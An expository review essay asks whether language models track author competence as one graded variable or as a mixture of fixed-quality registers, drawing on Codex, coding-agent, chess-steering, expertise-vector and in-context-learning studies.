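# Does a language model represent author competence as one graded variable or as a set of separate registers?

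## How the quality of a prompt affects the quality of a language model's output

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment, given the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of human writing. The training procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the program's internal numbers so that the word or fragment the author wrote becomes more probable. To generate text, the program starts from a text called the prompt, draws the next word or fragment from its probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

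A language model is trained to predict text, and nothing in that training favours good text over bad. Human writing varies widely in quality, so a good guess about how a page continues depends on how good the page has been so far. A model given faulty work to continue therefore tends to produce more faulty work, even when it does better after a better opening. The prompt-quality effect is this change in output that comes from the apparent competence of the prompt. How the model produces this effect is less clear. It might hold one graded estimate of the author's competence, or it might match the prompt to one of many learned kinds of text, each with its own level of quality.

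### The Codex experiment of 2021

An early demonstration comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which described Codex, a family of models now of historical interest. OpenAI had trained these models further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. The largest solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming exercises with automatic tests, when it had one attempt at each.

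For an appendix on alignment, the team took 30 of these problems and wrote one subtly wrong solution to each. One function, for example, should list the planets whose orbits lie between two given planets, but it returns an empty list unless the planet nearer the Sun is given first. Codex then attempted 158 problems in each of three conditions. In one, the prompt showed three other problems with correct solutions before the new problem. In another, the three solutions contained the bugs, and in the third there were no examples. The team drew the examples at random from the 30 and never included the problem under test. Some prompts also included a comment instructing Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

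The team sampled at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the program draws from them. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature near 0 makes the program almost always pick the most probable option. A temperature of 0.2 turns probabilities of 60% and 40% for two continuations into about 88% and 12%. Unlucky draws therefore affect the output much less, so a fall in quality probably means that the prompt changed which continuation the model rated highest.

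Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so it was capable of better code than it wrote from the problem statement alone.

Codex had no wrong answer to copy, because the bugs were in solutions to other problems. It also did better after correct examples, so its worse results after buggy ones were not due to inability. Chen and colleagues considered whether buggy code could hurt performance simply because it is unusual input, whatever it implies about the author. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen ordinary mistakes, such as loops that stop one step early and single-character typing errors. This argument is reasonable,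 but it is based on what the training data contains rather than on a measurement of the effect.

Codex was close to a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. Companies now train base models further, using human ratings or automatic checks to reward helpful and correct answers, to produce assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. This later training rewards success at the task rather than similarity to the preceding text, so it might remove the effect.

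### Faulty context in later models

It has not done so, at least for code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested five coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. (A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching, editing and running code.) The researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred, removed the code there, and had the agents fill the gap. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

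With insecure code nearby, the share of completions that compiled and withstood the known attack fell by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. As with Codex, the agents often had ability that their code didn't reflect. When the team asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code just after writing it, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases.

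The agents appear to have imitated a template, so this result may not reflect an estimate of the author's competence. When the team asked the agents why they had written the code that way, 76.5% of the answers cited another, similarly flawed piece of code as the pattern, although a model's stated reason may not be the real cause.

A second experiment by Sun and colleagues is more informative. Three of the agents wrote small web services in a folder that already held up to five finished services, none of which the new one needed. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing services lowered the rate of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. But when the existing services had flaws that could not arise in the new task, the effect was small and went in no consistent direction, even when the agents were told to follow the existing style. If the agents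 had inferred that the surrounding programmer was generally careless, they should have made more mistakes of other kinds too, and mostly they did not.

This is weak evidence against a single shared estimate of competence. Each condition had 288 programs per agent, and even matching flaws had an effect of only a few points, so a weak spillover could have gone undetected. The agents' extensive later training may also have weakened their general inferences about the author without weakening their tendency to follow local patterns.

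Imitation is an even more obvious explanation when the prompt contains a wrong answer to the very problem at hand, as it does in much of the recent work:

- Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, placed incorrect solutions in a conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier reply. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding.
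- Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, one or two failed drafts and told them to check each draft first. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points, and by less in the strongest models. In an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions resembled the structure of the wrong draft more closely than solutions from a fresh start did. An explicit statement that the draft was wrong did not restore performance.
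- Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, used the programming assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor. They cut a defective snippet out of a file, put it back nearby as a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, and had the assistant fill the hole. Defects rose by more than 20% on average. Comments of the same length without defects did less harm.

These experiments show that errors in a prompt make a model's output worse. They are weak evidence about whether the model infers an author, since a model that simply reused the text of its prompt would behave in much the same way. An older result has a related weakness. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found that one potential bug in a half-written program cut a small code model's pass rate by more than half, but the bug was part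 of the program that the model had to finish.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the later experiment closest in design to the Codex test. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the newest step, so an inherited wrong total did not count against the model. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of past errors rose. It also fell in very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which were almost perfect when the record contained no errors.

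When the Qwen3 models reasoned at length before each answer, they stayed accurate even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the models' later training rewards success over plausible continuation, and the models worked out each turn without referring back to earlier answers. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a Qwen3 reasoning model's accuracy fell from 65% to 41% on a set of competition problems after one wrong draft. Reasoning therefore seems to protect a model much better against earlier wrong answers than against a wrong draft of the current answer. That would make sense if the two effects have different causes, and only the effect of earlier answers resembles an inference about who is writing.

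A model can also produce bad output when the prompt has no fault. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by giving them the code that came before a line with a known historical bug. GPT-4 completed such lines correctly 12.27% of the time, compared with 29.85% for ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs matched the historical bug exactly, which suggests that the models had memorised the buggy code during training.

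### Prediction as inference about the author

Text carries evidence about its author, and an estimate of the author improves the next guess. A file with three careless mistakes in it probably came from someone who will make a fourth. Skill is a latent variable here: a quantity that nobody wrote down in the text but that helps to predict it. Probability theory gives the rule for using one. If *a* ranges over the possible authors, then

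p(next text | prompt) = Σₐ p(a | prompt) × p(next text | prompt, a)

The predictor averages its predictions of how each possible author would continue the prompt, giving more weight to authors who fit the prompt better. The weight on author a, p(a | prompt), is the posterior probability of that author given the prompt. It is proportional to how common the author is in the training data times the probability that the author would have written the prompt.

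Suppose there are only two authors, equally common. The careful one puts a bug in 10% of functions and the careless one in 60%. Before any evidence, the chance that the next function is correct is the average, 65%. If the prompt contains three buggy functions, the careless author would produce such a run with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and the careful one with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The posterior probability of the careless author is therefore more than 99%, and the chance that the fourth function is correct drops to about 40%. Three correct functions would have raised it to 86%. The authors' abilities are fixed throughout, so the prediction changes only because the predictor's estimate of which author is writing changes.

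Inferring the author's competence from the preceding text lowers a language model's training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. After three bugs, a predictor that ignores authorship still puts the chance of another bug at 35%, when the true figure is about 60%. Its average loss is 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a predictor that has updated on the bugs. Across billions of documents, gains of this size create strong pressure to track whatever reveals the quality of the writing.

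Chen and colleagues gave much the same explanation, informally, for Codex. They expected the model to continue confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, even if it was capable of better. The formula describes what an ideal predictor would output, but not how a trained network arrives at something similar or, in particular, what kind of thing *a* is.

### Competence, style and register

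Competence is how often an author's work is correct or good, by a standard independent of its style. Style is the manner of the writing, including its wording, layout and spelling. Work can be good in one and bad in the other. For example, there is a famous false proof that all horses have the same colour. It starts with a single horse, which matches itself in colour. It then assumes that the horses in every group of *n* match, and considers a group of *n* + 1. The first *n* horses match, and so do the last *n*. These two sets overlap, so all the horses match. The proof reads smoothly when written in good textbook prose, but it is wrong because the two sets do not overlap when there are only two horses.

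A writer can spell terribly and still give a sound proof. For example, someone posting on a forum, all in lower case, might begin with "supose root 2 is a/b in lowest terms", note that *a* squared is then twice *b* squared, work out that *a* and *b* must both be "evan", and stop at "contradicton".

A register is a variety of text tied to a situation, such as a forum answer, a textbook or a beginner's homework. Each register has its own style, and most have a typical level of competence, so the three are easy to confuse. For the same reason, a model can predict text better by treating misspellings as evidence of mistakes, even though a misspelled proof may be valid. The Codex experiment mostly avoided this confusion. Its planted bugs left the layout and problem descriptions looking ordinary, so correctness varied much more than style.

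To study competence separately, researchers need a measure that ignores style, such as the Elo rating in chess. An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players. A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

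### One scale or many registers

On the graded-competence account, one continuous variable, shared across subjects and styles, sets the quality of the output. On the register-mixture account, the model assigns weights to a finite set of learned registers, each with a fixed quality. In the formula, *a* is a position on a scale in the first account and an entry in a list in the second. Few researchers defend either account in this pure form, and both are best understood as reconstructions of ideas that people usually hold loosely or combine.

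A model's output alone may not show whether it represents author competence as one graded variable or as separate registers, so much of the evidence comes from inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a property from these activations, such as whether the current player in a chess game is strong or weak. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In steering, researchers add a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, there is a vector for playing skill in a chess model.

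If a language model represents author competence as one graded variable, a prompt might be able to call up more competence than any author in the training data showed. Suppose that the best programmer in the data makes a mistake in one function out of a hundred. One mistake in a thousand is then a further point on the model's scale, and a prompt might be able to indicate it with flawless examples or a stated level of skill. The model could represent that level but might still lack the knowledge to perform at it. If the model has instead learned a set of separate registers, a prompt can at most select the best one, with its error rate of one function in a hundred.

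## The case for a single graded competence variable

The graded-competence account describes a document by three hidden quantities: its topic *t*, its style *s*, and a number *c* for the competence of its author. Together they replace the author *a* in the formula for prediction, which becomes

p(next text | prompt) = Σₜ Σₛ ∫ p(t, s, c | prompt) × p(next text | prompt, t, s, c) dc

The integral sign, ∫, does the same job as the sums, but for a quantity that varies continuously.

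The account adds two assumptions. Quality rises smoothly with *c*, and the same *c* acts in every subject. One way to write both is to say that an author of competence *c* gets a task in subject *k* right with probability

qₖ(c) = Φ(eₖ + wₖc)

Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, passing 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. eₖ measures how easy the subject is, and wₖ, which is always positive, measures how much competence matters in it. Only *c* is the same for all subjects.

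Suppose that *w* is 1 for both programming and mathematical proof, and *e* is 0 for programming and −1 for proof. An author with a competence of 1 then writes a correct function 84% of the time and a correct proof 50% of the time. An author with a competence of 2 does so 98% and 84% of the time. A prompt full of buggy code should therefore make the model's proofs worse, even if the prompt contains no proofs.

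Style (*s*) can be evidence about competence (*c*), but it is a separate quantity. If *c* rises while *s* stays fixed, the lower-case forum poster should reason better and still misspell "contradiction" as "contradicton". The papers that support parts of this account do not assert all of it.

### The economy argument

The main theoretical argument for a shared variable is that a predictor can use it to predict errors while learning fewer values. Suppose the training data covers 50 subjects in 20 styles. A predictor with a separate quality for every combination has to learn 1,000 values and needs examples of each combination. A predictor with a shared *c* needs two values for each subject, plus one for the competence that each style suggests, which makes 120. It can also give a reasonable estimate for combinations that are rare in the training data.

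A shared variable also helps prediction within a single document. In the example of the careless and careful authors, with error rates of 60% and 10%, a document might contain three buggy functions followed by a statistical calculation. If careless programmers are always careless statisticians, a predictor that applies its estimate of the author's carelessness to the calculation lowers its average loss from 0.80 to 0.67, the same gain it would get on a fourth function.

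The saving depends heavily on that "always". If a careless programmer is a careless statistician only three times in four, the chance of a mistake is 47.5%, and the two losses are 0.69 and 0.72. Halving the correlation between the two skills, from 1 to 0.5, cuts the saving to about a quarter, from 0.13 to 0.03. In general, the saving is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation.

The case for a single variable assumes that people's abilities are correlated enough to matter. Psychologists have found since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, although the correlations are well below 1. But a test gives everyone the same tasks, while authors choose their subjects. A chemist mostly writes about chemistry, so the chemist's weak grasp of tax law rarely appears in the training data. However, haste and tiredness probably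 affect everything a person writes in one sitting, which would raise the correlation within a document. The assumption is plausible, but test scores do not establish it for the text that models learn from.

A model could also get some of the benefit without a single *c*. It could learn general signs of carelessness, such as contradictions and abandoned steps, and use them to update a separate estimate for each subject.

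The closest published argument, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), concerns truthfulness. It proposes that models group authors with common features into personas. A model could use a persona to distinguish true statements from false ones, and to predict how its members would behave in contexts where they never appear in the training data. Like a single competence variable, one persona would serve for many topics. But personas are groups of authors, and a model might have a handful of them rather than a continuous scale.

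### Inferring the author from the text

The more general claim that models infer properties of authors has better support. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model sometimes partially represents the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations affect what it generates. Competence is not one of those properties, but the same reasoning applies to it.

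Andreas illustrated the claim with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its contributors believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both. Each article was a list of ten statements by one contributor. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token of an article identified the type of contributor with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first type, 89% of its output was statements that this type believed.

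This shows that a network trained only on prediction can learn to infer who is writing and use that inference. It doesn't support a graded variable in particular, because the contributors came in three distinct types.

Andreas discusses an older experiment that found something closer to a scale. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single unit inside it tracked whether a review was favourable. The unit predicted whether the star rating was high or low with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen the ratings. Setting the unit to one extreme or the other made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. A network can therefore represent a property of many different texts as one number, at least when the property is as pervasive as a reviewer's approval.

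Andreas's most relevant example for competence is TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, an early large language model answered truthfully about 38% of the time. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The examples in these prompts concerned other questions, so the model could not have copied its answers from them. Some general trait of the supposed author carried over to new topics, as we would expect if the model used a shared variable. But the professor and the conspiracy theorist also write in different registers, and the prompt stated that the professor wished to be truthful. Andreas cautioned that such findings show only narrow parts of an author's state that are useful for particular tasks, not a general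 representation.

### A skill vector in a chess model

Chess removes much of this ambiguity, because a list of moves has almost no prose style and the players have ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models from scratch on 16 million games from the website Lichess. One had 25 million parameters in 8 layers and the other had 50 million in 16 layers, both tiny by the standards of commercial models. They learned to predict the next character in games written as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The text included neither the players' ratings nor the rules of chess.

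More than 99% of the models' moves were legal, and the larger model scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300 Elo. In a sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not simply replaying games from memory.

Karvonen then tested whether the models represented the players' skill. Karvonen trained linear probes on the 512 activations after each layer to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. On new games, the best probe of the larger model was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on an untrained network of the same size was right 69.3% of the time, presumably because even random processing preserves some information about the moves. The 21-point difference comes from prediction training. The skill probe was most accurate at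 the final layer, whereas probes for the position of the pieces peaked earlier. Karvonen suggested that the model first computes the position and some possible moves, and that its estimate of the player's skill then influences which move it selects.

To test whether the model used this estimate, Karvonen computed a skill vector. The most successful version was the model's average activations in 2,000 games by strong players minus its average activations in 2,000 games by weak players. This vector has 512 numbers and points from weak play towards strong play. While the model played, Karvonen added a small multiple of the vector to its activations at several layers, for every character of the game. Subtracting the vector should make the model play worse.

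The models played 5,000 games against Stockfish in each condition. Half of the conditions used the normal starting position, and half used positions reached by 20 random moves. A draw counted as half a win.

| Model and starting position | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
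| Larger model, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games from the standard starting position, adding the vector raised the larger model's rating by only about 23 points, while subtracting it lowered the rating by about 490, as calculated with the Elo formula. Karvonen attributes this to the training games, whose average rating of 1690 was higher than the model could reach. The model was already imitating players better than itself, so pushing it towards stronger play could help only a little.

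Random moves changed this. A game that opens with 20 of them looks like it was played by terrible players, so a good predictor should predict more terrible moves. On Karvonen's reading, the model could still play well from these positions but was predicting weak moves. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the vector also supports it, since this raised the larger model's win rate by a factor of 2.6. The vector is the same in every position, so it cannot indicate which move is good in a particular one, and the extra wins must have come from ability the model already had.

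Karvonen's experiment is the clearest demonstration of the prompt-quality effect working through an internal estimate of skill. Karvonen found a candidate for this estimate inside the network, and changing it changed the quality of play. In the Codex experiment, Chen and colleagues could only infer such an estimate from the output.

### What the chess result leaves open

The experiment is much weaker evidence that the estimate is graded. A probe that sorts players into two classes, with everyone in between left out, would succeed whether the model had a continuous scale or just one category for weak players and another for strong ones. Karvonen's first probe, which tried to predict the rating itself, was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude guess was seldom far off, and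 we can infer little from the modest improvement about how finely the model distinguishes skill levels.

The probe may also be detecting a feature that usually accompanies skill rather than skill itself, as Karvonen acknowledged in the blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*. The 99.4% figure needs particular care because the probe was trained on normal games and could only classify games as weak or strong, so it might have classified any sufficiently strange game as weak.

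A graph of playing strength against the amount of vector added would be more informative, but the paper reports only the best setting found for each condition, from a search that was not exhaustive. These settings differed in the layers edited as well as the amount added. For the larger model, Karvonen added the vector at layers 11 to 15 and subtracted it at layers 1 to 15. The same multiple of the vector may also have different effects at different input lengths. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, which edited a chess model's representation in a similar way, found that edits should shrink exponentially as the input gets longer for the output to remain valid.

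When Karvonen added too much of the vector, the model produced illegal moves and random characters, so the reported results use settings that kept more than 98% of moves legal. In a second post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen noted that the vector recovered only about half of the performance lost to the random moves. The method may be too crude to recover the rest, or the model may have real difficulty with unfamiliar positions. Either way, the large gain came from recovering suppressed skill. The steered model's best result, 72.3% from the standard position, corresponds to a rating of about 1470, so the experiment does not test whether a model can exceed its best authors.

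Finally, chess is only one subject, so even a continuous skill variable in a chess model would not show whether a language model uses the same variable for chess, tax law and Python. This limitation also applies to Maia-2, the chess model studied in *Playing Dumb* (2026), which receives the player's rating as an input.

### Expertise directions in language models

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) provide the nearest ordinary-language equivalent of Karvonen's vector. They wrote sentences in which a user claims expertise without naming a subject, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others in which the user is a beginner. They used the difference between the average activations for the two sets as an expertise vector, and tested it on three small assistant models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with career questions from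 20 occupations.

Adding the vector generally made the models' answers more complex, as measured by standard reading-level formulas, and subtracting it made them simpler. The size of the effect varied by occupation. The vector also affected a different task, in which the models read the résumés of 111 candidates for a computing job and decided whether to hire each one. The smallest model accepted 49.6% of candidates without steering, 74.6% with the vector added and 24.8% with it subtracted. For the larger Gemma model, adding the vector made no difference, but subtracting it reduced acceptances from 78.4% to 52.7%.

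A direction derived from sentences about no particular subject thus had effects in many subjects, as a shared variable should. But Fuentes and Mueller also measured how far the activations pointed along the direction when a user mentioned an occupation. The score was nearly always higher when the occupation matched the question. For example, a nurse who asks about nursing gets a higher score than a nurse who asks about software. This suggests a common scale on which the same person has a different position for each subject. Such a scale would keep much of the graded account's simplicity, but it contradicts the assumption that one value of *c* applies to every subject.

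The result also concerns the person the model is addressing. An assistant might give an expert a more technical answer and a beginner a simpler but equally correct one. Fuentes and Mueller did not measure correctness, so their vector could control how a model adapts to its reader without affecting how correct its answers are.

Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, did measure correctness. They computed a vector for each of 29 occupations by subtracting average activations on general requests from average activations on requests suited to the occupation. They added these vectors to seven assistant models answering multiple-choice exam questions. In the larger models, a vector tended to raise scores in its own subject and related ones, and to lower scores or leave them unchanged elsewhere. At the higher of two strengths, the mathematician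 vector raised one model's mathematics score by 25% and its electrical engineering and computer science score by 11%, but lowered its medicine score by 8% and its psychology score by 14%.

If competence were a single variable, a vector that improved mathematics by making the supposed author more capable should have improved psychology too. The results fit subject-specific expertise better, but the evidence is weak. The 25% gain took the score from 0.24 to 0.30 on questions with four options, where guessing gives 0.25. The vector for an electronics technician raised the mathematics score by the same amount. Potertì and colleagues also chose the best layer and position for each vector using the same questions on which they reported the gains, which favours settings that did well by chance. When they asked another model to interpret the vectors that had helped, it identified the intended occupation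 in only 16% of cases.

### Graded quality within and across subjects

A more direct approach is to give a model texts of varying quality and see whether its activations vary with quality. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) reports that linear probes can distinguish human writing from text that a machine has translated into another language and back, and suggests that models may encode quality as a direction. But the probes did much better than chance from the first layer, where a network has done little processing. They may have been detecting a style, the typical wording of machine translation, rather than quality.

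*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) comes closer to separating levels of correctness. The researchers ran 20 collections of text, covering four subjects at five levels of wrongness, through the base model Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how far its activations pointed along directions for eight traits, including dishonesty and overconfidence. Within a subject, text that was more wrong generally gave a higher dishonesty reading, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. The overconfidence reading rose with each increase in wrongness in all four subjects.

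This is some of the better evidence for a graded quantity, because it covers five levels and comes from a model that had received no further training. But the readings started at different values in different subjects. For sports, the dishonesty reading rose but stayed below zero, so no single threshold could separate better text from worse across all four subjects. Each reading is also an average over a collection, so it could rise because the model represented each text as slightly more dishonest, or because it represented a larger share of the texts as thoroughly dishonest.

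Other experiments train a model on one subject and look for effects in others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They repeated this with many training settings. Unsafe advice could reflect malice rather than incompetence, but the graded account can explain the pattern of results.

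If a single tendency *c* sets the rate of unsafe answers in every subject *k* through the formula Φ(eₖ + wₖc), then inverting the S-shaped function Φ converts each subject's rate into a linear function of *c*. The converted rates for any two subjects, plotted against each other, must therefore lie on a straight line whose slope is the ratio of their weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that they approximately do. When training could alter every layer, one line accounted for 97% of the variation between the converted medical and do-it-yourself rates, across models of different sizes and from different developers.

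Two separate tendencies that both grow with more training could also produce straight lines, so the lines do not prove that there is one variable. In the simplest version of the single-variable account, the weights are fixed, and the slope should not depend on how the researchers trained the model. Yet for the same two subjects, the slope was 0.63 when they altered only the three earliest layers and 0.37 when they altered only the three latest. Training the late layers evidently taught the models something more specific to medicine. Excessive flattery, by contrast, spread to other subjects almost one for one, whichever of these layers the researchers trained.

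Evidence from training on actual mistakes is also mixed. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model that learned a typical student misconception also became worse at problems to which the misconception did not apply. A general drop in competence would explain this. But when the training data also included correct examples, the model still learned the misconception, and its accuracy on other problems held steady or improved. It could therefore represent a specific weakness without becoming less competent overall.

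Such spillovers may also be unrelated to competence. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) compared models trained on false material with models trained in the same way on true material. In one comparison, training on false material lowered accuracy on a broad set of exam questions by 4.39 points, only 0.31 points more than training on true material did, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the loss looked like ordinary forgetting, which happens when further training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

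*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 sets of paired examples and found that steering worked best when the differences within the pairs all pointed in a similar direction. If a single variable controls competence, the difference between expert and novice work should point the same way in history as in algebra. Fuentes and Mueller derived their vector from sentences about expertise, and the direction those sentences share might not appear in the work of experts and novices themselves.

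Steering also seems better suited to changing a model's dispositions than its use of knowledge. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse when the model had to imitate public figures, which requires facts about them. Steering also made the output less coherent and less relevant to the question. Competence in most subjects requires both a disposition to be careful and detailed knowledge, so a vector that changed only the disposition could make a model sound more expert without correcting many of its mistakes.

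## The case for a mixture of registers with fixed quality

The register-mixture account explains the prompt-quality effect without a number for competence. It describes a model as holding a finite set of registers, numbered 1 to *K*. Each register *r* has its own distribution of text, which covers wording, layout and characteristic mistakes, and a typical quality *qᵣ*, which is how often its authors get a task right. The formula for prediction becomes

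p(next text | prompt) = Σᵣ p(r | prompt) × p(next text | prompt, r)

The prompt appears twice on the right. In the last factor it supplies the content, such as the theorem that the next lines should prove. In p(r | prompt), the weight of each register, it supplies evidence about what kind of text this is. Only the weights affect quality, because training has already fixed every *qᵣ*. The expected quality of the output is therefore a weighted average:

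Q(prompt) = Σᵣ p(r | prompt) × qᵣ

Suppose a model has three registers of mathematical writing, and the prompt begins a proof in lower case, with two misspellings but no mathematical error. The last column gives each register's posterior probability.

| Register | Share of training text | Chance of such an opening | Proofs that are correct | Weight after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 10% | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% |
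| Forum answer | 60% | 10% | 75% | 40% |
| Homework | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% |

The expected quality falls from 66.5% to 54%, although the prompt contained no mathematical errors. The 54% figure reflects uncertainty between homework and forum answers rather than a mediocre author, since no register on the list has that quality.

The register-mixture account requires only that a model learn the statistics of a register. It does not require the model to memorise passages, as the models in the study by Guo and colleagues apparently did when they repeated historical bugs exactly. A model that has learned the statistics of homework can write an answer that no student ever wrote, with the kinds of mistakes students make and at about the rate they make them. The account therefore does not predict that a model will fail on new problems.

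### Why recognising the source may be enough

A text's source often indicates its quality before any mistake appears. Much of the web's text comes from a small share of its sites. In the web text used in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig et al., 2025), 0.2% of the sites supplied 42% of the text, and 2% supplied 65%. Registers are also easy to recognise from the text alone. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson et al., 2025) cites classifiers that identify the registers of web pages almost as well as people do.

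Suppose all the careless programmers post on one forum and all the careful ones on another. A model that recognises the careless forum from its layout will predict a 60% error rate for the first function. It predicts as well as a model that has already read three bugs, so a separate estimate of competence would not improve its predictions.

A model has to learn to recognise registers in any case. Style affects almost every word of a document, while competence matters mainly at the points where the author could go wrong, so training probably rewards recognising style earlier and more strongly. After that, the model needs to learn only one more value for each register, its level of competence.

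This weakens the economy argument for a shared competence variable, which was that it needs only 120 values, compared with 1,000 for every combination of subject and style. Most of those combinations are very rare. Few people, for example, discuss tax law in the style of a games forum. If 80 combinations make up nearly all of the training text, storing one quality for each takes 80 values, fewer than the shared variable needs. The list gives poor predictions for rare combinations, but they contribute little to the training loss.

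### How a prompt selects one component

The mathematics of selection comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. For example, if a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, the model continues with "Polish". Xie and colleagues proposed that the model has recognised a familiar kind of text rather than learned a new task. Here the familiar text is the short biography, in which a nationality usually follows a name.

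They represented each kind of text, which they called a concept, as a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and produces one word at each step. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". The next state depends only on the current one, and each concept has its own probabilities for these moves. Each document is generated by drawing a concept at random and running its model. The training data is then a mixture of hidden Markov models, and an ideal predictor averages over concepts as the formula above averages over registers.

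Each example in the prompt multiplies a concept's weight by the example's probability under that concept. If an example is twice as probable under the right concept as under a wrong one, ten such examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of 1,024. In general, *n* examples multiply the relative weight by exp(n × rₙ), where *rₙ* is the average log ratio of an example's probability under the wrong concept to its probability under the right one. If *rₙ* settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially, and almost all the weight ends up on the right one.

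A prompt made of separate examples, however, does not look like a document from the training data. A biography does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable under every concept, and they could favour a wrong one by chance. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictor still selects the right concept if the evidence inside each example outweighs the errors the jumps can introduce. Its error then falls to the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows. Longer examples contain more evidence, which makes the condition easier to meet.

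To test this, the team generated about 10 million words of an artificial language from five concepts and trained small networks on them. The networks completed prompts with up to 64 examples, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 words and the most and longest examples, a 4-layer Transformer (the standard design for language models) was right 60% of the time, and a 16-layer one 85%. Further examples did not help when the training data came from a single concept or consisted of random transitions between words. Changing the order of the same four examples could alter accuracy by 10 to 40%, so the networks were not ideal predictors.

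The most relevant result for the register-mixture account is that in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. A model that had stored a fixed list of concepts would fail in this way, because a prompt could select a concept from the list but not add one. However, training on only five concepts gives a network little reason to learn anything more general, and later experiments on task diversity have varied the number of training tasks.

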